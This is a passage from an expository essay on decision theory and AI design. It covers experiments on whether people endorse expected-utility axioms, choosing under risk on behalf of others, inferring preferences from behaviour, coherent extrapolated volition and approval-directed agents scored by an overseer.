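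Six of the rules were standard axioms, including independence, transitivity and stochastic dominance. On average, about 85% of people selected each one. People who selected an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not select it, a difference that could easily be chance.

Across the six axioms, people resolved 47% of the conflicts by changing their lottery choices and 13% by dropping the axiom, and they left 37% unchanged. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, but they don't claim this of violations in general.

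The average combines very different rates. People changed their choices in 66% of conflicts with transitivity but only 34% of those with independence, the axiom that matters most for expected utility. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom to check whether people would accept any rule they were shown. Under the opposite of independence, someone who prefers A to B must reverse that preference whenever both options carry the same chance of yielding C instead. Only 14% of people selected this rule in the laboratory, compared with a quarter of the 500 people in a second experiment online. The next table shows what people did after selecting a rule and then breaking it.

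| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Left alone | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the remaining cases, people changed something but were still inconsistent. Online, people who had selected the opposite of independence, an absurd rule, were exactly as likely to change their choices to fit it as people who had selected independence were to change theirs to fit independence. This makes it hard to treat revisions towards independence as a sign of insight. Some of the people who selected the absurd rule were probably confused, and people who scored better on questions about the instructions were more likely to select independence and less likely to select its opposite.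 That is evidence that independence appeals to people who understand it, but the revisions add little to that evidence.

The online participants also took a cognitive reflection test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit the independence axiom and 17% dropped the axiom. Among those with above-average scores, 27% changed their choices and 30% dropped it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if reflection favoured independence, but it is weak evidence about what people would decide after long thought, because the test measures only a few minutes' care with puzzles.

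### Attempts to repeat the result

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed these data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirm that people say they want to follow the standard axioms. But they find evidence that people regard their violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter says that someone who picks A from a menu of A, B and C should also pick A from a menu of just A and B. They find no such evidence for stochastic dominance or for independence in the sense of the Allais choices. They suggest that the more demanding axioms may be too complex for people to see how they have broken them, even with an explanation. The new experiment tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it provides no new data on independence in the Allais sense.

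Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, made larger changes to the design. They left out the axioms' opposites because they worried that sensible axioms look better next to absurd ones. They called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of rules, and let people revise all their choices, including those that had caused no conflict. They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what they would have won with the other option, which might make them want to avoid regret.

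Herweg and colleagues' main analysis covers 237 people and four axioms, not including independence. On average, 61% of people selected each axiom, compared with about 85% in the earlier experiment. They call a violation intentional if the person kept the choices that broke the axiom and declined to endorse the axiom at the end. If the person endorsed the axiom and changed their choices to fit it, the violation counts as a mistake. About 70% of the violations that fell clearly into one of these groups were intentional.

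Much of the disagreement between the two experiments comes from whom they count. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had selected the axiom, which leaves out anyone who rejected it. When Herweg and colleagues exclude such people from their data, the share of intentional violations falls from 73% to 43% for transitivity and from 45% to 13% for stochastic dominance. Neither method is obviously wrong, because excluding these people measures whether those who like an axiom want to live up to it, while including them measures whether people in general accept it.

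The label "intentional" may also be too generous. Someone who ignored the axiom, chose carelessly and then clicked through the revision screens would count as an intentional violator. Herweg and colleagues reply that 29% of this group changed their minds about the axiom during the experiment, so at least those people were paying attention, but the other 71% did not change their minds. More than half of the participants also behaved in ways too mixed to classify. The headline figure, that 52% of people reject at least one axiom on purpose, is a share of the remaining 45% or so, so these people make up less than a quarter of all participants.

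The most surprising violations were of stochastic dominance, which almost every decision theorist accepts. This is one of the choices, in euros:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. In an earlier experiment with smaller stakes, 42% of people picked the second. They may have wanted to avoid the regret of getting nothing in the last column when they could have had €30. But when Herweg and colleagues listed each lottery's prizes and their total probabilities, none of 112 people chose a dominated lottery. Most decision theorists would say the columns had made it hard to notice that the second lottery was worse. The people who stuck to their choice after seeing the columns again might say instead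 that the list hid a good reason for it.

### How far these experiments reach

On reflection, people revise towards transitivity fairly reliably, but whether they move towards or away from independence depends on the argument they read and on who takes part. The experiments therefore don't show steady progress towards expected utility. People aren't simply agreeing with whatever they are told, though. If they were, most would have accepted the opposites of the axioms, and Slovic and Tversky's participants would have switched sides as soon as they read the other argument.

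Tiredness also affects whether people revise their choices. In a version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment where making one's own choice cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unrevised the first time an axiom came up and 65% the last time. Many unrevised choices are therefore probably not considered judgements. In other studies cited by Herweg and colleagues, people could reconsider their choices without any axiom being mentioned, and on the whole their choices became more consistent with expected utility. That is harder to explain as deference, since nobody had told them what consistency would require.

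Learning about one bias can also affect others. In one experiment based on Ellsberg's urn, people saw how much money they were losing by avoiding unknown odds. They became more willing to accept unknown odds, though not indifferent between known and unknown ones. They also took more risks with known odds, although the lesson had given them no reason to. Trying to discover a person's reflective attitude to risk in this way might therefore change it by accident.

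Nearly all of this evidence comes from sessions of about an hour in front of a screen, with small sums and known prizes. One exception is a survey on retirement saving by Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball, in which people who saw that their answers were inconsistent tended to revise them towards the axioms. But saving for retirement is still a choice one person makes about her own life. None of these experiments asked anyone to choose for billions of others, to weigh a one-in-a-billion chance of a vast future, or to think about a problem for months. People who decide they were wrong to give up expected value for certainty in a $30 lottery might still think a world government should do so.

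### What experts conclude after years of thought

Philosophers who work on Newcomb's problem have had a long time to think about it, and they still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 40% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31% towards taking one, while the rest were undecided, unfamiliar with the problem or held some other view. In the first survey, in 2009, 31% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Among those who took a side, support for two boxes fell from about 60% to about 56% in eleven years, so there is little sign that either side is winning.

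Specialists lean more strongly towards taking both boxes. Of the 31 decision theorists who answered in 2009, 19 favoured both boxes and 8 favoured one. But LessWrong readers, many of whom had also thought about the problem at length, preferred one box by more than nine to one, so we can't infer from the specialists' answers that expert reflection leads to CDT. The two groups had different reading lists and admired different teachers. People may also join a field partly because they already find its usual answers convincing. The surveys can't separate these effects from the force of the arguments, because people weren't randomly assigned to the groups.

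Reflection has still brought a good deal of agreement. Nearly everyone who studies the problem accepts the same facts about who ends up richer and what the choice can affect. The remaining disagreement is about which of these facts should decide the matter. More thought may resolve it, but two careful people who started with different intuitions could also reflect for a lifetime, make no mistakes that the other could point to, and still choose differently.

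## Why follow the procedures people actually use?

If careful people can reflect for a lifetime and still disagree, it may seem better to stop looking for the right theory and decide the way people already do. This approach is most appealing when one person chooses for another. Suppose a doctor must pick a treatment for an unconscious patient. The first treatment is certain to shorten his life by two years. The second has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years. The second is slightly better on average, but the patient has always avoided gambles like this and would have chosen the first. Many people would say the doctor should choose the first too.

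The two treatments come from a survey by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). On one view, the doctor should defer to the patient. On another, the doctor may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including her own. On a third, morality requires a particular attitude whatever the patient thinks. Thoma finds no agreement on which view is right.

### Heat or ice

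Buchak (2017) defends a Risk Principle in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*. Under this principle, when we choose for another person, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it. If we don't, we should assume that they have the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have.

In her example, an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would help a pulled muscle a little. We can put made-up values on the results:

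| | Spasm | Pulled muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 12 | 0 |
| Ice | 4 | 6 |

Heat has the higher expected value, 6 against 5. But Buchak has suggested that a reasonable person could care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half (reported in Mogensen, 2022, *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*). At that upper limit, risk-weighted expected utility gives a 50% chance of an improvement a weight of 1/6. Heat is then worth 0 + 12/6 = 2 and ice is worth 4 + 2/6 = 4.33, so we should use ice. If the risk function is a power of the probability, heat becomes the better choice once the chance of a spasm passes about 66%, compared with 43% for someone who maximises expected value.

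Buchak contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose tastes we don't know. If most people prefer chocolate, we have good reason to buy it. But the fact that most people would risk the heat is not a good reason to impose that risk on a stranger who may be in the minority. Her explanation is that we owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off than to someone who ends up fairly well off but could have done better. Thoma's survey mentions the contrary view that we may take risks for a vulnerable person if only a gamble could give her a minimally decent life.

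Whether we should defer to people's attitudes to risk at all may depend on what such an attitude is. Suppose the doctor chooses the second treatment and the patient is lucky. If the patient's caution was only a method for getting more years of life, he has everything he wanted. If he also disliked being exposed to the danger, he has still lost something. Thoma thinks the usual reasons for respecting people's values clearly cover the second kind of caution but may not cover the first, just as a shopper who always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces has no complaint if a friend brings her the right-hand one.

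People who choose for others don't consistently defer to those people's attitudes to risk. A meta-analysis that Thoma cites found little relation between what people predicted others would choose and what they chose on their behalf. They were sometimes more cautious than they would have been for themselves and sometimes less. An AI that copied how people choose for others would therefore not reliably respect anyone's attitude to risk. The argument from representation is a moral argument about whose attitudes should count, and following it can mean departing from common practice.

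### Caution on behalf of future people

We don't know how future people will feel about risk. Buchak concludes that we should be very cautious when making decisions that affect them most, and she applies this to climate change. Pettigrew's argument about hastening extinction relies on a refined version of the same principle.

Mogensen objects that respecting many people's attitudes at once is harder than it looks. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function r(p) = p². They can keep what they have or flip a coin to decide who gets everything.

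| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what they have | 5 each | 5 each |
| Toss the coin | Afryea 11, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 11 |

The coin toss is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each of them, so both would rather keep their 5. But the toss is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11. A planner who adds up welfare before applying their risk function sees no risk and tosses the coin, against the wishes of both. Respecting their wishes means turning down a certain gain in total welfare.

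Mogensen thinks respect for people's attitudes favours doing what Afryea and Beom-seok both want. But he argues that this approach may fail when our choice affects how many people exist, as nearly any choice about the long-run future does. Applying a cautious risk function to total welfare avoids this problem, but we can no longer justify it as a way of respecting anyone. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk. If a government raised its citizens to love gambling, it could not use that preference to justify gambling.

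Buchak also uses the Risk Principle to argue for giving extra weight to people who are worse off when dividing benefits. Nebel argues in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that her approach recommends some choices that everyone affected would rationally reject, and others that guarantee a worse distribution. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) rejects Buchak's assumption that people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone. In a July 2026 talk, Buchak (2026) presented a general scheme for taking risks for others, whether or not we know their attitudes to risk.

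### The moral proxy problem

When an AI makes a choice that a person used to make, it may be unclear whose attitudes it should follow. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem (*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, 2022). The AI could act for the individual who would otherwise have chosen, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for those who control many such systems at once, such as designers and regulators.

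Thoma imagines an AI that coordinates rescues and can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three and otherwise saves nobody. Many thoughtful people would choose the first, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. But a designer might have to settle 100 such cases with a single rule.

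| | One rescue | 100 independent rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first accident | 1 saved for certain | 100 saved for certain |
| Always the second accident | 50% chance of saving 3 | 150 saved on average, with about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100 |

The cautious choice looks reasonable each time, but repeating it is almost certain to lead to more deaths. In another of Thoma's cases, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two. If cars face this choice 100,000 times, always staying in lane kills about 300 people and always changing lanes kills about 200.

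The risks are independent, so imposing a rule on every rescue doesn't change the odds in any of them. A person who preferred the certain rescue still has the same reason to prefer it. This is therefore not a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by agreeing to a common rule.

Thoma sees serious drawbacks on both sides. Since reasonable people differ about risk, there is a case for letting users choose their own settings, and it seems unfair to hold a car's owner responsible for a gamble she would have refused. But the designer is making thousands of choices at once and can foresee their combined outcome. Engineers usually program AI systems to maximise the expected value of some measure of success. Thoma points out that this adopts the designers' perspective, often without anyone noticing.

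The argument from totals depends on having enough independent choices. If the team's chance of saving three people were 34%, going to the second accident would still have the higher expected value, at 1.02 lives. But it would take about 27,000 rescues before the chance of doing worse than the cautious rule fell below 1%. The rescues might also not be independent. If all 100 depended on whether the same bridge was still standing, the bolder rule would save 300 people or none, with equal probability.

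Dividing the galaxy is like the single bridge, because it happens once and one mistaken forecast could affect every part of it. So the strongest objection to copying human caution in everyday AI decisions mostly doesn't apply to choices that determine the long-term future. Part of the case for copying it doesn't apply either, because the AI is not replacing a person who used to make this choice.

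### Rules of thumb for people who can't see far

Another reason to keep human methods is that nobody can do the calculations a theory would require. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, start from the decision whether to get up early. Getting up early might make a philosopher more productive, which gives her a tiny chance of writing something people will still be reading in two thousand years. If effects like this make up most of the value of an ordinary choice, she can't tell which option is better, and trying to find out would take several years, far longer than she has to decide.

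They reject several quick solutions. Gathering more evidence takes even more time, and its own long-run effects are just as unclear. Choosing by precise probabilities could make the decision depend entirely on whether getting up late has a 10⁻¹⁴ or a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe, a difference nobody can judge. Ignoring probabilities below some threshold doesn't help either, since it's unclear which side of the threshold these probabilities fall on. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if the long-run effects cancelled out in just those cases where there is some evidence pointing each way.

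Their own solution is to ask which procedure it is rational for her to use, rather than which option is best. Simple rules that leave out most of the distant effects can lead to good decisions without demanding too much of her.

A rule that ignores the distant future is best when people know almost nothing about it, or when estimating it would take too much effort. As a rough example, suppose getting up early is better for someone by 2 units today, and the long-run difference follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 units. If she follows long-run estimates that are pure noise, she gets up early only half the time and loses 1 unit on average. But if the estimates' correlation with the truth is above about 0.0025, she does better by following them, because the long-run stakes are so large.

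Although the second condition is easy to meet for alarm clocks, it is hard to meet for a constitution that will last a million years. Thorstad and Mogensen themselves say that large decisions about the long-term future should be difficult and demanding. Their argument also concerns how to reach a decision, so someone who accepts it can still judge the results by expected value. It gives a government good reason to use simple rules, but not specifically the ones people already use.

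### Habits that have survived

Human habits have an advantage over a new theory because people have tried them. A finance ministry that requires two signatures for every large payment will sometimes miss a good opportunity. But an official who maximised expected value might drop the second signature whenever she was confident enough, and discover too late that she was overconfident. People also tend to stop and look for a mistake when an argument reaches an outrageous conclusion. This habit is hard to justify within expected value theory if the stakes are high enough, but it protects people from errors in their own reasoning.

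Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, gives a more general reason for caution. He thinks decision theory should describe idealised deciders because doing so helps explain what real people do. But he thinks we shouldn't try to be more like these deciders, because much of what they do makes sense only because they differ from us. For example, an ideal decider doesn't need a rule against driving after drinking, because she could safely decide each night whether to drive home.

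People have tested their decision procedures mostly on choices that give them feedback, and choices that determine the long-term future rarely do. For these long-term choices, the record supports general safeguards such as second opinions and slow approval, but not people's particular attitudes to risk or their answers to Newcomb's problem.

### Could an AI learn how people decide?

If we want an AI to decide as people do, it would need to learn something more general from people's choices than how to imitate them, because there are no examples of people settling a galaxy for it to imitate.

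In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person's behaviour and infers her *reward function*, which gives a number for how much she wants each result. To do this, it also needs a *planner*, a description of how she turns what she wants into actions, including her biases. Her *policy* is the resulting behaviour in every situation. Inferring the reward function is difficult because the system has to infer the planner too, from the same behaviour.

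Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate them. Take the woman in Allais's first choice, who prefers a certain $24,000 to a 33/34 chance of $27,000. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Reward for the certain $24,000 | Reward for the gamble | What an AI serving her would pick |
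|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: she takes what she wants most | 1 | 0 | The certain $24,000 |
| Anti-rational: she takes what she wants least | −1 | 0 | The gamble |
| Indifferent: she takes the certain money whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | Either |

Watching her for longer doesn't help us work out what she wants. Whatever she does in a new situation, we can give that action a reward of 1 and call her rational, give it a reward of -1 and call her anti-rational, or say that she acts that way regardless of what she wants. Even an AI that knew what she would do in every situation, but nothing about how she turns what she wants into actions, could not rule out serving her at least half as badly as possible.

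When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate the woman's policy. A few more lines turn a program for that policy into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are close to the simplest possible.

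A sensible explanation would probably be more complicated. For example, she might want money but give certainty too much weight, and the explanation would have to specify how much too much in every kind of situation. In one experiment, people's bids for goods rose with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her biases would need thousands of details like this. Even if we found that account, reversing both the planner and the reward would give an equally good and only slightly longer explanation, in which she wants the opposite of everything. This half of the argument is less secure than the proof, since nobody has a formal definition of a sensible explanation.

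People manage to understand one another, so they must be assuming more than simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for these shared beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Looking inside someone's head might help, but only partly. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and matches his bet while holding a very strong hand. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. We could tell which if we could read the steps of her reasoning, but first we would have to know which of her brain's signals stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner.

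The result matters less for copying a human procedure than it first seems, because copying requires only people's policy, and all three explanations in the table give the same policy. An AI that acts on people's reflective procedure has to correct their mistakes, so it needs to separate the planner from the reward. In practice, an AI that copies people needs to do this too, because it will face situations for which it has no data. For example, whether it should prefer certainty when the stakes are galaxies depends on whether the woman's preference was a value or a quirk of small gambles.

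### Attempts to learn human biases

Much work on inferring rewards assumes that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This works badly when someone keeps making the same mistake. If a man on a diet passes a bakery every day and gives in nine times out of ten, the inferred value of a doughnut to him is ln 9, or about 2.2, units higher than that of walking on.

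One remedy is to tell the system which biases to look for. In 2015 Owain Evans and colleagues built models that infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. Another remedy is to have the system learn a planner, meaning a model of how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann thought one early attempt at this was promising. It used a flexible planner that starts out noisily rational and adapts to fit a person's systematic irrationality. Rohin Shah and colleagues published a test of this approach in 2019, with mixed results. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but they had to use an approximate planner, which lost more accuracy than the learning gained.

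In simulations by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan in 2021, a system that treated a systematically biased person as if her errors were random could do worse than if it had learned nothing from her. But when the system had the correct model of her bias, it could learn more about her goals from her behaviour than it would have if she were perfectly rational.

Predicting behaviour has advanced much further. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models did. This is impressive progress towards learning people's policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even when the policy is known perfectly, so better prediction can't by itself show which choices were mistakes.

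### Exploitable, divided and out of their depth

Copying people's procedures also means copying their inconsistencies, which others can exploit. Suppose a woman has both of the common Allais preferences and holds a ticket that pays $24,000 if a number drawn from 1 to 100 is 34 or lower. For $1, a dealer offers to swap it for a ticket that pays $27,000 if the number is 33 or lower. She prefers the second ticket, so she pays. After the draw, the dealer tells her only whether the number is 34 or lower. If it isn't, neither ticket pays and she has lost $1. If it is, she now has a 33/34 chance of $27,000 and would prefer a certain $24,000, so she pays another $1 to get her first ticket back.

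She could avoid this by thinking ahead and refusing the first swap, or by deciding in advance to ignore the second offer. It is also not obvious that being exploitable makes someone irrational, and Pettigrew (2018) denies that it does in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, when discussing people whose values change over time. Ordinary people rarely meet such a dealer. But an AI that copied her preferences and controlled a large share of the world's resources would attract many, and a rival with a copy of the AI could search for sequences of offers it would accept.

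People tend to treat risk differently when the stakes are small and when they are large, in ways that expected utility theory doesn't allow. In a talk at the Global Priorities Institute, Thoma pointed out that although this combination violates the theory, the theory gives no basis for choosing which attitude to adjust. A designer who wants a consistent version of human practice has to make that choice, and can't do so just by looking at what people do.

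People also differ in how they make decisions. Cars can have separate settings for different people, but the world can divide the galaxy only once. One proposal is to use the population's average attitude to risk. Buchak notes that typical attitudes give extra weight to the best cases as well as the worst, so a society designed around them would, oddly, favour the very rich as well as the very poor. Averaging also can't resolve disagreements about Newcomb's problem, where the only options are to take one box or two.

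Even people with identical psychology can disagree because they start from different positions. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook, illustrates this with two people of different wealth who face the same final outcomes. Similarly, suppose two delegates must each choose between ending up with 200 star systems for certain and a coin toss between 100 and 300. One delegate's country now holds 100 and the other's holds 300. Under prospect theory, using Kahneman and Tversky's estimates from students, the first delegate sees possible gains. The certain option is worth 57.5 to her and the gamble 44.5, so she plays safe. The second sees losses. The certain option is worth -129 to him and the gamble -108, so he gambles. According to the textbook, predicting people better doesn't make prospect theory the best theory for an artificial agent, but an AI dealing with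 people should still take their way of reasoning into account.

Finally, people developed their habits without exact copies of themselves, near-perfect predictors or decisions about galaxies. The lack of near-perfect predictors is a smaller problem than it seems, because people have always lived among others who can partly read their intentions. Someone whose friends can tell that she keeps her promises gets help that a known cheat doesn't, much like the hitchhiker in the desert. But friends read people imperfectly, and no tradition covers cases where a copy is certain to make the same choice.

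### Is there a rational person underneath?

Faced with these problems, a designer might try to keep what people really want and remove the mistakes. Many behavioural economists take this approach to public policy, which critics call preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it assumes a strange picture of human beings, in which a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices.

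Suppose a diner takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. He feels like having whichever he sees first, and he needn't have made any error of fact or logic in either case. Even with perfect information and unlimited powers of reasoning, he might still feel that way. An economist who wants to know which he really prefers may therefore find no underlying preference for a policy to respect.

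The criticism supports following people's actual procedures, because it removes one reason to think that something better underlies them. It is also a problem for the reflective standard if that standard assumes that reflection *uncovers* a procedure people already have. The woman in Allais's choices, for example, may have no hidden attitude to risk that her two answers distort.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that we can make sense of purification without an inner agent by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this account, the diner could notice that his preferences conflict and change them, as people do when they find two of their beliefs can't both be true.

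This preserves the idea that he can improve his preferences, but it doesn't determine how. Always taking the cake would be as consistent as always taking the fruit. If he settles on fruit, he may have formed a new preference rather than discovered an old one. In that case, an AI told yesterday to serve his true preference would have had none to serve.

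## Why follow the procedures people would endorse on reflection?

Even if the diner has no hidden preference, he can still decide how he wants to choose from now on. Under the reflective standard, an AI or institution acting for him should use the method he would settle on after long, well-informed thought, even if he never does the thinking.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the best-known version of this idea. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose if they knew more, had thought for longer and were closer to the person they wish they were.

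Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone. Yudkowsky proposed it as the goal of a superintelligent AI, which would estimate what people would want under these conditions and act on the wishes they would share. If those wishes favoured a different definition of its goal, an ordinary constitution or no AI at all, the AI would replace itself or shut down.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses CEV as the main example of *indirect normativity*, in which designers describe a way of finding the right goal instead of stating the goal. He lists the goal as one of four design choices, along with the AI's decision theory, its epistemology (the beliefs it starts with and how it learns from evidence), and whether people review its plans before it acts. Designers could specify the decision theory directly, by naming CDT, EDT or UDT, or indirectly,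 as whichever theory we would have wanted the AI to use if we had thought long and hard about it. Bostrom considers the indirect route because philosophers found many of the problems with the leading theories only recently, so there may be others that nobody has noticed, and a flawed theory could be disastrous in an AI that controls the future.

### How ways of deciding differ from goals

Yudkowsky meant CEV to cover more than goals, since it extrapolates everything that affects our choices. But a way of deciding is harder to extrapolate than Fred's wish for a diamond. Fred is mistaken about a fact, and he changes his answer once he learns it. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem mostly agree on the facts, so reflection would have to change their minds about which facts matter. Fred can also open box B and see that he chose well, but opening the opaque box won't show anyone whether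 they chose rationally.

An AI's goals alone also don't determine what it chooses. Two AIs with the same ranking of possible worlds could take different numbers of boxes in Newcomb's problem if one follows CDT and the other follows EDT. Bostrom points out that people could adjust an AI's goals to compensate for a decision theory they disagree with. Suppose people would favour taking one box on reflection, but engineers have already built an AI that follows CDT. It values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one. If its goals also counted leaving the small box behind as worth $2,000, it would take one box. But people would have to foresee every kind of case in which they disagreed with CDT and limit the bonus to those cases. Otherwise the AI would also leave money behind when people would want it to take the money.

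### Rating acts instead of worlds

Christiano's proposal gets rid of the gap between goals and acts by asking people to judge the acts. He starts from the usual approach. Let U(w) be how good a person would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI then takes the act a with the highest value of

E[U(w) | do(a)],

the expected goodness of the world if it does a. Even if everyone agreed about U, someone would still have to say what "if it does a" means, which is what CDT and EDT disagree about, and how likely each world is. In his post on Arbital, Christiano replaces U with U′(a), which is how good the person would judge the *act* to be after the same reflection. The AI takes the act with the highest value of

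E[U′(a)].

In the first formula, the AI averages over what might happen if it acts, and in the second, over what the person might conclude. The second formula doesn't require the AI to have its own theory of what "if it does a" means, because the person will have applied hers when she rated the act.

Christiano admits that this feels like a cheat. He argues that it removes a philosophical commitment and leaves the engineering problem unchanged, since the AI still has to predict the consequences of its acts well. He thinks U′ may even be easier to define than U, because acts are more familiar to people than possible worlds are. Possible worlds are vast, and people might have to become very different before they could judge one.

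Judging an act requires understanding its consequences, so the reflection has to be powerful, but it only needs to be as wise as the AI. If an act would have a wonderful effect that the AI can't foresee, the AI couldn't have chosen the act for that reason under either formula. Christiano's remaining worry is that no real AI will calculate a number for every possible act. It will have many parts, and "maximise expected U(w)" might keep those parts working together in a way that "maximise expected U′(a)" would not.

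The proposal removes fewer commitments than it seems to at first.

| Commitment | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| What "if the AI does this" means | The reflecting person decides |
| How likely each possible world is | She decides, but the AI still needs beliefs about what she would conclude |
| How to treat risk | She can give risky acts low ratings, but the AI maximises the expected value of her ratings |
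| Who reflects, for how long and with what information | The designers still decide |

In Newcomb's problem, even a small chance that a person would endorse EDT on reflection can determine what the AI does. Suppose the AI faces the 99% accurate predictor and doesn't know whether the person would end up following EDT or CDT. If she followed EDT, she would rate taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000. If she followed CDT, she would rate taking both exactly 1,000 higher than taking one. Let c be the AI's credence that she would follow EDT. Taking one box has the higher expected rating when c × 979,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000, or when c is above about 0.1%. So the AI would take one box even if it were 99% sure that she would end up following CDT.

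That result depends on her rating acts in dollars. If she gave 1 to the act she thought rational and 0 to the other, the AI would take one box only if c were above 50%. Christiano's formula doesn't specify a scale, so the designers have to choose one, and their choice can determine how many boxes the AI takes.

### Whose decision theory governs the behaviour?

Christiano developed a more practical version of the idea, which he calls approval-directed agents. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each act if he considered it at length, and takes the act with the highest expected rating. Hugh is free most of the time because Arthur only has to predict his ratings.

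The design avoids one kind of lock-in. An AI that pursues a fixed goal with a bad decision theory might never correct the theory, whereas Arthur would change how it makes decisions if Hugh would approve of the change. Nobody has to decide in advance how to handle strange cases. However, Arthur takes a brilliant step only if it can find the step and Hugh would recognise it as good, so it can be no better than the weaker of the two.

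Hugh also has to be careful how he rates risks. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best act 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing safely, 0 for waiting, and −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so Arthur waits. Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate the act by what Arthur knew at the time.

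With an approval-directed agent, the overseer uses one decision theory to estimate how much good an act has done, and the agent uses another to work out which act will get the best score. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld 2019) proves which of the two governs the agent's behaviour. Its two main cases are versions of Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

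In one version, the overseer sees how much money the agent has made and uses that amount as the agent's score. She has nothing to estimate, so her decision theory makes no difference. An agent that follows EDT expects a score of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 if it takes one box and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. An agent that follows CDT treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed and takes both.

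In the other version, someone secretly invests the winnings, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, so she has to estimate how much it made. If she follows EDT, she treats the choice as evidence about the contents and gives a score of 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Even an agent that follows CDT then takes one box, because its choice causes its score. If she follows CDT, she doesn't treat the choice as evidence. With a credence of 50% that the million was there, she gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, and an agent that follows either theory takes both.

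| What the overseer scores | Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Boxes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | Either | One |
| The money | CDT | Either | Both |
| The act | Either | EDT | One |
| The act | Either | CDT | Both |

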